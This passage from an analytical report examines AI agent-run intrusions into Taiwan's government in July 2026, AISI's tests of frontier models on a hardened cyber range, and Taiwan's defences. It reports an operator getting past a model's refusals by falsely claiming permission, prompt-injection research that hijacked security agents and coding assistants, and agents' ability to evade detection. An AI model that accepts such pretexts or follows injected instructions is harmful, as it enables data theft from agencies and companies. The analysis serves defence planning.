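The gaps alone could produce such a difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose an intrusion takes 300 steps, and each needs two minutes of computer time. An agent that reads results almost instantly would finish in 10 hours. A person who spends another 15 minutes reading and deciding after each step would need 85 hours, or nearly 11 eight-hour days. Three people working in shifts around the clock could finish in about three and a half days, so a well-staffed group can make up much of the difference. The advantage is largest for an attacker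 who works alone.

### Breadth and the choice of targets

The July agents worked on many systems at once, but within one government. The best figures for attacks on many victims come from a criminal case. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes one operator who started 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September, almost entirely unattended, and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Sela's employer, the security company Gambit, recovered the operator's server.

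RedJuliett, the China-linked group that used an automated website scanner, probed at least 75 organisations in six months. Sela's operator started on new targets at roughly 40 times that rate. The true difference is probably smaller, because Recorded Future could see only part of RedJuliett's activity, while Gambit had the operator's own files. Online shops may also be easier to attack than ministries, and thieves have less reason than spies to be careful.

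Cheaper attacks should also make more targets worth attacking. If each attempt costs $25 and about a quarter succeed, as in Sela's case, each success costs the attacker about $97, so any victim worth more than that is worth attacking. If each attempt required $10,000 of skilled labour and the success rate were the same, a victim would have to be worth more than about $39,000. Spies don't value targets in dollars, but they also have to choose where to put their effort. Using agents could make it worthwhile for them to attack a small county office or a minor supplier that no human team had time for.

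That inference concerns how many targets attackers choose, and there's little sign that agents change what attackers want. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals. In July, people probably chose the government as a target, and we don't know who chose the energy companies. An agent can read documents that describe a system's purpose, so Trey Ford of Bugcrowd went too far when he told SC Media that an agent can't know which of 21 systems matters most to the organisation that owns them. Still, the July evidence doesn't show whether the agents understood what they were stealing.

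### At most 19 working weeks

Eight sub-agents running for four full days would total 8 × 96 = 768 agent-hours, or about 19 forty-hour weeks, which is a rough upper limit on the work done in July.

The real running time was almost certainly lower, because Dream reported at most eight agents per wave and there may have been long gaps between the 12 waves. If a typical wave used five agents for three hours, the total would be 180 agent-hours, or four and a half 40-hour weeks.

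An agent-hour also isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. Digital Today reported that the model finished it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, about 70 times as fast. That ratio doesn't carry over to the July agents' 768 agent-hours. It would equate them to more than 25 years of full-time expert work, which is longer than anyone would need to find interfaces without logins and guess predictable passwords.

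Other agent-hours replaced very little human work. The July agents searched sample code that gave them no way in, and they repeatedly checked one another's findings. A human attacker would have scripted most of the password guessing, so an agent's hours on that task might have saved a person only a few minutes. Agents also wait for slow servers, as people do.

The 768 hours are therefore an upper limit on how long the agents ran, and we can infer little from them about how much labour the operator saved. For that we'd need to know how long a competent human team would have taken to get the same records. If two people could have done it in two 40-hour weeks, the agents saved 160 hours of work, minus the time people spent building and supervising the system. Dream hasn't published an estimate of how long a human team would have taken or how much time people spent on the system.

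### What the UK's December test measured

Current models are considerably better at this work than those available in July. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

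*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is from the fastest run, which cost about $50.

AISI gave the models a goal and no further help. The institute had worked with a security company and the NCSC to strengthen the network's design, and it hadn't planted a route for the models to find. In April, the best model had finished a smaller, weakly defended network with a planted route in only 3 of 10 attempts.

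Most of the test conditions listed by Zorz and by Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) made the task easier, which matters a great deal for any comparison with a real government.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier |
| Nobody watched the network or responded to the intrusion | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start | Easier |
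| Some Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked the latest updates | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

The setup error put the models roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold, though they still had no login details. The test therefore didn't measure how well they would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve it.

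The test does show that these models can get through much stronger defences than the July agents met, at least when nobody is trying to stop them. Results on other tests are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

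A hacker can't simply rent the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested. OpenAI limits a more permissive version to approved security users and monitors it, Thesis9 reports. These safeguards may not stop everyone, since the July operator got past an AI model's refusals by claiming to have permission. Models that anyone can download are a more reliable option for hackers. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these trail the leading models by about seven months on AISI's smaller network. If that gap held, a downloadable model might match GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027. AISI warned earlier this year that the gap could not be used to predict whether downloadable models would repeat the leading models' latest jumps.

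### Cost and skill

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) described the July operation as cheap, according to SecureWorld, but nobody has published its cost. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in AISI's test. If each July agent had cost the same, the maximum of 768 agent-hours would have cost about $8,400. The operator's model and its price are unknown, so the actual cost could have been very different.

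Before agents, i-Soon charged customers about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. That price had to cover failed attempts and profit, whereas the $25 in Sela's case and the $168 in AISI's cover only the cost of running the agents. Comparing these figures therefore exaggerates the saving, but the gap is large enough that agents are probably still much cheaper than people once somebody has built a working system.

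Building that system still takes skill. The July system needed careful human tuning, according to the Dream report that CyberScoop quoted. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that attackers no longer need highly skilled operators to break in. Both could be right if the builder and the user are different people. For example, if a skilled programmer spends 400 hours on a system and other people use it against 100 targets, the programmer's time comes to four hours per target.

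A test by the American defence contractor Booz Allen supports the idea that software can supply much of the skill. The company tried 18 AI models against a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap agent framework then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that judging a model alone understates the risk. The company wants the United States to invest more in AI for both attack and defence, which would be good for its business.

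Tenable believes the barrier to entry has already collapsed, because a lone operator in Zhuhai put together tools comparable to those used in July. But that operator's agent apparently didn't break into anything on its own, so similar tools don't guarantee similar results. Sela's operator is better evidence for Tenable's claim, although we don't know how skilled that operator was.

### Adaptation

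Agents can try something else very quickly, as the 31-second correction shows, but they don't always do so. The Zhuhai agent gave up after two products, and the agents in the September campaign kept working from a false finding after more than 27 failed tests. Given these cases, Ford's comment to SC Media that an agent "never runs out of ideas when one path fails" seems optimistic.

The December test provides better evidence of inventiveness. Zorz reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in earlier tests.

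We can't say whether agents adapt faster than the people who previously attacked Taiwan, because nobody has published how long those people took to change methods. Any answer based on the July intrusion would also soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

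### Could agents stay hidden for months?

Human crews still have the better record of staying inside networks. BlackTech was active on a Taiwanese media company's network for a year, and Flax Typhoon kept long-term access to dozens of organisations. The July operation lasted four days. MODA says it noticed the activity that month, and Dream's accounts conflict on whether the agents kept any access afterwards.

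Searching exhaustively makes it harder to stay hidden, because each action gives defenders another chance to notice. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed. A person who takes 1,000 actions would have about a 10% chance of being noticed, compared with about 83% for an agent system that takes 17,600, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Agents also leave different signs of an intrusion. Flax Typhoon mostly used programs that its victims already had. Tenable estimates that the July agents and similar systems did little of this, so defenders should look for automated behaviour, such as many systems being scanned within minutes. Password guessing is easy to notice, but what follows can be hard to detect because, as Cardiet points out, a correct password produces an ordinary successful login whether a person or an agent enters it.

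An operator could tell agents to act rarely and to stop when an employee logs in. Keeping an agent waiting costs almost nothing, while a human crew has to be paid for months of waiting. Avoiding a single bad mistake may be harder. In one of Sela's cases, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which might not matter to a thief but would have exposed a spy's intrusion.

Current tests don't settle whether AI agents could stay hidden inside a ministry for six months, because none of the tasks is equivalent to that. Nobody was monitoring AISI's December test network, so the models had no need to hide. Irregular's shorter tasks include evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, but those 22 also cover network attacks and finding software flaws.

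The lack of a known case of agents staying hidden for a long time isn't good evidence that they can't, because most known agent-run intrusions date from the past year. If agents had entered a Taiwanese agency in July 2026 and were going to stay hidden for a year, nobody would have found them yet. For now, the best evidence is the NCSC's finding that agents are noisy, but the NCSC also warns that future frameworks might be designed for stealth.

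### The dispute over economics

Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that the number of skilled operators once limited sophisticated attacks, and that agents are starting to remove this limit. One person could then direct the equivalent of a team. Ford argues that the cost of a capable intrusion has "fallen off a cliff" while the cost of defending an organisation hasn't changed. According to SecureWorld, Dream similarly argues that the economics of attack have changed faster than those of defence.

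Tenable calls the agents' methods "additive, not transformative", since the July agents used familiar weaknesses and didn't need a new software flaw. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that defenders could find and fix many of these weaknesses before an agent exploits them.

All of these people work for companies that could profit from the views they express. Thomas recommends continuously testing a network's possible attack paths, which is close to what Frenos offers. Ford says defenders need human experts as well as machine speed, and Bugcrowd connects companies with human security researchers. Tenable sells products that find exposed systems and weak logins, so it benefits if customers believe familiar weaknesses are the main problem.

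The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Tenable's phrase is about methods, and Tenable also says that agents have made attacks much faster and lowered the barrier to entry. Thomas doesn't claim that the methods are new, and the NCSC agrees with both. An old method can become far more dangerous when it takes little money or effort to use, as happened with spam email.

Whether this amounts to a large change for Taiwan depends on Thomas's premise that skilled people were scarce.

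### Was skilled labour the limit?

There is some evidence that a shortage of hackers wasn't what limited China-linked groups. i-Soon's employees complained about low pay, which would be surprising if the company had struggled to find hackers. It also sometimes broke into organisations first and looked for a buyer afterwards, which suggests it could carry out more intrusions than its customers ordered. But i-Soon was only one company, and its low pay may mean its staff weren't very good.

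Flax Typhoon barely used the access it had, so it would also gain little from easier break-ins. Agents could still help if it lacked people to explore its footholds, since they can do that work. No public source gives the number of hackers China's security services employ or hire, so we can't choose between these explanations with much confidence.

If contractors are plentiful, agents should help small actors more than the state. Suppose a set of agents can do the work of ten people. An intelligence service with 200 operators would gain 5% in capacity, while a thief working alone could do the work of eleven people. A large service could run more agents, but only if it had enough worthwhile targets and enough people to supervise them. The small operators behind BOSSAI and the attacks on retailers fit this prediction, although careless amateurs are also the easiest users of agents to catch.

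Beijing could still benefit without running any agents itself. If a freelancer can break into a Taiwanese agency for a few hundred dollars, more freelancers will have stolen files to sell, and the security bureaus can buy those files for less.

The main bottleneck may come after the theft, when analysts have to read the stolen files, decide which ones matter and connect them with what the service already knows. An analyst who spent two minutes on each of the 2,564 personnel records taken in July would need about two working weeks just to read them. If analysts were already behind, agents that steal more files would only increase the backlog.

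AI models can also help with that work by translating, sorting and summarising documents. For a state with years of unread stolen data, this would be a bigger gain than faster break-ins, and it doesn't require an agent to enter anybody's network. Outsiders could see almost none of it, because the reading would happen on the service's own computers. The July intrusion is not evidence for or against China doing this.

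### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The NCSC thinks AI favours attackers for now. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He doesn't consider autonomous defensive systems mature enough to rely on.

Mistakes can do more harm to defenders than to attackers, which helps explain the difference. An attacker may lose one target out of a hundred if its agent crashes a server, but thousands of employees can't work if a ministry's defensive agent wrongly shuts down the login service. The ministry therefore has good reason to make its agent ask a person before acting, but the agent then loses much of its speed.

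The evidence from real attacks is recent and still thin. When Martin reported Chismon's argument on 22 September, software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Finding new software flaws is getting cheaper for both attackers and defenders. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a serious flaw that AI models missed in May, found for $43 in July and found for about $4 in September. This evidence covers only one flaw and comes from a company that sells this kind of search. A software maker can run the same search before an attacker does, but an office still running an old version gets no benefit until somebody installs the fix.

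The advantage therefore probably depends on the defender. A company with a large security team can use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses, while a small agency may have no one to act on the results. For this reason, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving small businesses, local utilities and volunteer software projects free tools, money and technical help.

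## How has Taiwan responded, and do its defences fit attacks run by agents?

MODA's monitors could have found the intrusion on any day from 1 to 20 July. The agents' last known activity was on 4 July and the first alerts came 16 days later, on 20 July, but that gap is not necessarily how long Taiwan took to notice the intrusion.

If the monitors noticed the agents on 3 July, detection worked well, but investigating or deciding whom to warn took the next two weeks, and the remedy would be faster warnings. If they noticed on 19 July, the warning went out quickly, but the agents had finished two weeks earlier without anyone stopping them, and the remedy would be better monitoring.

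Taiwan's cybersecurity law gives agencies one hour to report an incident, according to 謝 (2026), in *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩*. But an agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected, and reporting to the government is a separate step from warning other agencies.

The government discussed AI threats during the gap. MODA's *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a management meeting, records that a national cybersecurity council met on 9 July and discussed how to deal with the most advanced AI models. The short summary doesn't mention the intrusion, but this is only weak evidence that officials hadn't found it yet, because they would probably have kept an open investigation out of a published summary.

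### What MODA ordered afterwards

On 13 August MODA said the government had written guidance on AI threats, increased monitoring of agencies' systems and strengthened the sharing of threat intelligence between agencies, 謝 reported. MODA didn't name the guidance or describe its contents. The guidance is probably separate from the incident-handling guide the ministry published on 31 July, which helps companies' non-technical staff deal with six common problems, such as ransomware and stolen accounts.

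A more specific order followed in *因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026), a national alert that a Taiwanese university reposted on 31 August. It gave agencies one month to deal with three kinds of system:

- websites and systems that nobody needs any more, which agencies must shut down
- test machines and backup systems that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach, which agencies must move to internal networks
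- old equipment that can no longer receive security updates, which agencies must isolate or schedule for replacement

The alert cites AI threats and recent incidents without naming the July intrusion, but test and backup systems were the stepping stones MODA had described on 13 August. The order was a good one, though agencies will find it hard to list systems they have forgotten. Agencies also report the results to their own security chiefs, and MODA hasn't published how many met the deadline.

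Searching from outside, as the July agents did, can find what an inventory misses. The Institute was already developing a way to score how much each agency exposes to the internet, according to MODA's 2025 report to the legislature, *業務概況報告*.

MODA's monthly bulletin for July 2026 gives more detail about the damage than the August statement. It reports that hackers used OpenClaw, Hermes and other open-source agents against government websites, and that data leaked after they broke into a cloud service. They also exploited old flaws in individual sites, including flaws that exposed databases or files.

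The bulletin officially confirms both a data leak and the use of Hermes, neither of which MODA had mentioned on 13 August. It doesn't confirm Dream's figures. It covers the whole month and names no agency, so it may also include attacks by other operators.

None of the affected agencies appears to have published its own account of the intrusion. Legislators were already questioning the Institute's security over an alleged insider breach. CNA's *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026) reported on 29 June that MODA had admitted management failings after Institute staff allegedly used an internal weakness to reach sensitive data. An opposition legislator proposed cutting the Institute's funding by NT$10 million. Nothing connects that case to the July intrusion, which began two days after that report.

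### The warnings in March and May

MODA's March warnings about OpenClaw concerned its users' safety. The Administration for Cyber Security's *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026) warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions for an agent and downloadable add-ons could contain malware.

The Administration advised users to run the agent on a separate machine, give it its own accounts with limited access, and require a person to approve risky actions. It also told them to inspect add-ons before installing them and to store safety rules where the agent would reload them each time. This was sensible advice, but it couldn't have stopped an attacker who used their own agents.

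A warning in May was much more relevant. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* reports that the Administration told agencies and companies to use stronger logins, give accounts as little access as possible and turn off unnecessary test interfaces. The Administration argued that AI was changing the speed and cost of attacks but not the principles of defence.

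That advice covers most of the weaknesses the July agents exploited. The government therefore knew what to fix before the intrusion, but at least some agencies hadn't fixed it.

### Law, audits and exercises

Taiwan's legislature passed amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act on 29 August 2025. MODA told legislators that the changes revised official responsibilities, tightened management of organisations under the Act and addressed staffing. In its yearly report, MODA also linked the amended law to a ban on products that endanger national cybersecurity and to stronger checks on suppliers.

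MODA started a joint audit of suppliers in May 2026. With authorisation from 121 agencies, it planned to inspect 15 important IT companies against common standards, and the Institute had helped complete nine of the inspections by the end of July. The audit suits the history of attacks on Taiwan, since hackers have reached agencies through their contractors for more than twenty years. It would have helped less against the July break-in, which began at a government portal.

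The 2025 attack exercises are better evidence about the kinds of weaknesses involved in that break-in. Testers examined 3,823 public-facing systems at 71 agencies. They found 441 weaknesses at 39 of the agencies, or about one for every nine systems tested. MODA rated 20 of the weaknesses critical, 66 high, 15 between high and low, and 340 low.

Some of the weaknesses that testers found closely resembled the July ones. Testers often got in because a website handled database requests unsafely, failed to check a user's permissions or protected data badly. The July bulletin lists unsafe handling of database requests among the flaws that hackers exploited, and an interface that requires no login is an extreme case of failing to check permissions.

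The published results are less informative about the rest of the July break-in. They count the weaknesses in each system but don't report how many other systems a tester could enter with one stolen account. The exercises also included fake emails, and recipients opened the link or attachment in only 1.31% of cases. That is encouraging, but no published account of the July break-in describes phishing.

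MODA also audited 40 organisations in 2025. They scored best on dedicated staff and money, and slightly lower on technical measures than on strategy and management. Only nine had a separate technical inspection. An audit can confirm that an agency has a password policy, but finding out whether an outsider can guess the passwords requires testing.

With only a yearly exercise, new mistakes can also go unnoticed for months. Defenders could test more often by using agents, as the July operator did. If each test cost $168 in model use, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the UK's December test, testing all 71 agencies every month would cost about $143,000 a year. Larger networks would cost more to test, and people would still have to fix the flaws the agents found.

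Monitoring can also fail simply because it doesn't cover every system. The Ministry of Digital Affairs described a case in March in which an agency ran a project on a separate network and didn't include it in its security monitoring. The project's system let unauthorised people read and change participants' data, and the agency learned about the problem from outsiders.

The Act doesn't cover every organisation with sensitive data, either. In November the Administration's deputy head said hackers, helped by AI, had recently stolen about 8 million personal records from more than ten companies, 謝 reported. Bank SinoPac, the travel site ezTravel and the online retail company 91APP all had recent incidents, but none falls under the Act. They report data leaks to their industry regulators instead.

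Agencies under the Act were also still losing data. In early November the foreign ministry's consular bureau reported that hackers had broken into its website system and that some personal data had leaked. By then the one-month deadline in the August alert had passed, but nobody has said publicly whether the hackers got in through a system the alert covered.

### Which defences depend on speed?

Taiwan's main project for limiting trust between systems follows an approach called zero trust. A system checks every request for access, even if the user is on the office network or has already logged in elsewhere. In the invented Harbour Office, the clerk would have to prove their identity again and use an approved computer to open the personnel database.

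MODA reported that by October 2025, 39 agencies in the highest security category had adopted the identity checks and 20 agencies had adopted device checks. The internal systems that were entered with cracked accounts in July 2026 did not apply such checks to those accounts. Either the affected agencies hadn't joined the project or it didn't yet cover those systems.

Passkeys, which the Administration recommended in May, would have made the guessed passwords useless. The user's device holds a secret key and never sends it to the website. At each login the site sends a new random number, the device signs it with the key, and the site checks the signature. An agent can't guess that key, however many attempts it makes.

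Even a six-digit code helps a lot if the site allows only a few attempts. With five tries, someone who knows the password has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code. Across 85 accounts, the chance of getting into at least one is less than 1 in 2,000.

Sites also have to build these checks properly. In July, MODA described an agency website that sent its verification codes to the visitor's own browser, so attackers could get past both steps of the login. MODA did not link this case to the intrusion.

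| Defence | Likely effect on the July intrusion | Does it depend on reacting quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys or a second proof of identity | Would have blocked logins with guessed passwords | No |
| Closing test interfaces and unused systems | Would have removed some of the ways in | No |
| Fresh checks at each internal system | Would have made the cracked accounts much less useful | No |
| Monitoring and cutting off access | Could have limited the theft | Yes |
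| Installing security updates | Little known effect, because the agents mainly used weak settings and old design flaws | Yes, for newly published flaws |
| Sharing lists of hostile addresses | Useful only if the operator used known addresses | Yes |

The first three defences work against both people and agents, but agents make it more dangerous to apply them only partially. Suppose a government has 14 possible attack paths, the number the July system ranked, and each has an independent 20% chance of working. Agents that try all 14 have about a 96% chance of getting in. Closing seven paths lowers that only to 79%. But if 12 of the paths pass through the same login service, a check there that blocks all 12 lowers the chance to 36%.

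This is a good reason for Taiwan to start with its shared login. A human team might give up after a few failures, but agents can try every remaining path with little effort.

Defences that rely on a quick reaction are harder to adapt. The July agents ran about three attack waves a day, so a team that took 24 hours to respond would have faced about three more in that time. Automatic blocking is faster. By the end of July 2025, 205 organisations had applied for a MODA service that automatically updates their lists of hostile internet addresses, but an operator can get around such a list by renting a new address.

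Updates pose a different problem because there are so many. MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that about 66,000 new software flaws will be disclosed in 2026, partly because AI is helping people find them. MODA added that only about 7% of those disclosed so far were known to be under attack or were rated likely to be exploited. If that share held for the full year, agencies would have about 4,600 flaws to consider first, and each agency would use only some of the affected products.

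### Can AI defend the government?

In November, the digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-jing, described three strategies, 謝 reported: using AI for defence, protecting the semiconductor supply chain and removing unnecessary network connections.

Much of the AI work MODA has described involves analysis. By September 2025 the Institute had built tools to assess new software flaws, study attacks on decoy systems and trap malicious email, and was developing a language model tool to write security reports. In 2026 MODA encouraged outside researchers to use AI in a hunt for flaws in software the government relies on. These projects could help people find problems sooner, but MODA hasn't published results showing that they detect or stop agent-run attacks.

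Experts disagree on how much defenders need such tools. Choi Byungho of Korea University said that only AI can respond to attacks by Claude Mythos, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Mythos-Induced Security Shock'... "Defending Against AI Attacks Requires AI"*. But Australia's government told its agencies to fix long-neglected basics first and said they didn't need the most advanced models for effective defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

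The July intrusion supports the Australian advice, since a passkey protects an account however fast the attacker works. Choi's argument is stronger for attacks that use unknown flaws or move through a network in minutes, when a person may not have time to read the alert.

Defensive agents also give attackers a new target. In July, TWCERT/CC, which helps Taiwanese companies with security incidents, warned about "Friendly Fire", research showing that attackers could manipulate an AI agent doing security work into giving them remote control. MODA's July bulletin described a related weakness in coding assistants. The security company Wiz tested six assistants and tricked all of them into changing files outside their permitted workspace.

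Requiring human approval for risky actions would reduce this danger but slow the agents down. A reasonable compromise is to let defensive agents take small, reversible steps on their own, such as suspending one suspicious session, but require them to ask a person before shutting down a service. An attacker could still abuse this by triggering thousands of suspensions, so the agency would also need to limit the number of suspensions.

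Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center said in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that significant gaps remained in laws, technical capabilities and policies. "Every country, not just Taiwan, is still unprepared in this respect," he said.

Huang is probably right about technical capability, but governments had started making policies before July. In May, for example, Japan announced a package of measures against threats from advanced AI, according to MLex's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*. Taiwan also had a law, exercises and suitable advice. It failed in July mostly because agencies hadn't applied measures they already knew about.

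Applying the basics might not be enough against newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a strengthened network every time in the UK's December test. Nobody was defending that network, so the test doesn't show that the basics are useless. But it suggests that Taiwan's agencies will also need people or software that can notice an agent and cut off its access within hours.
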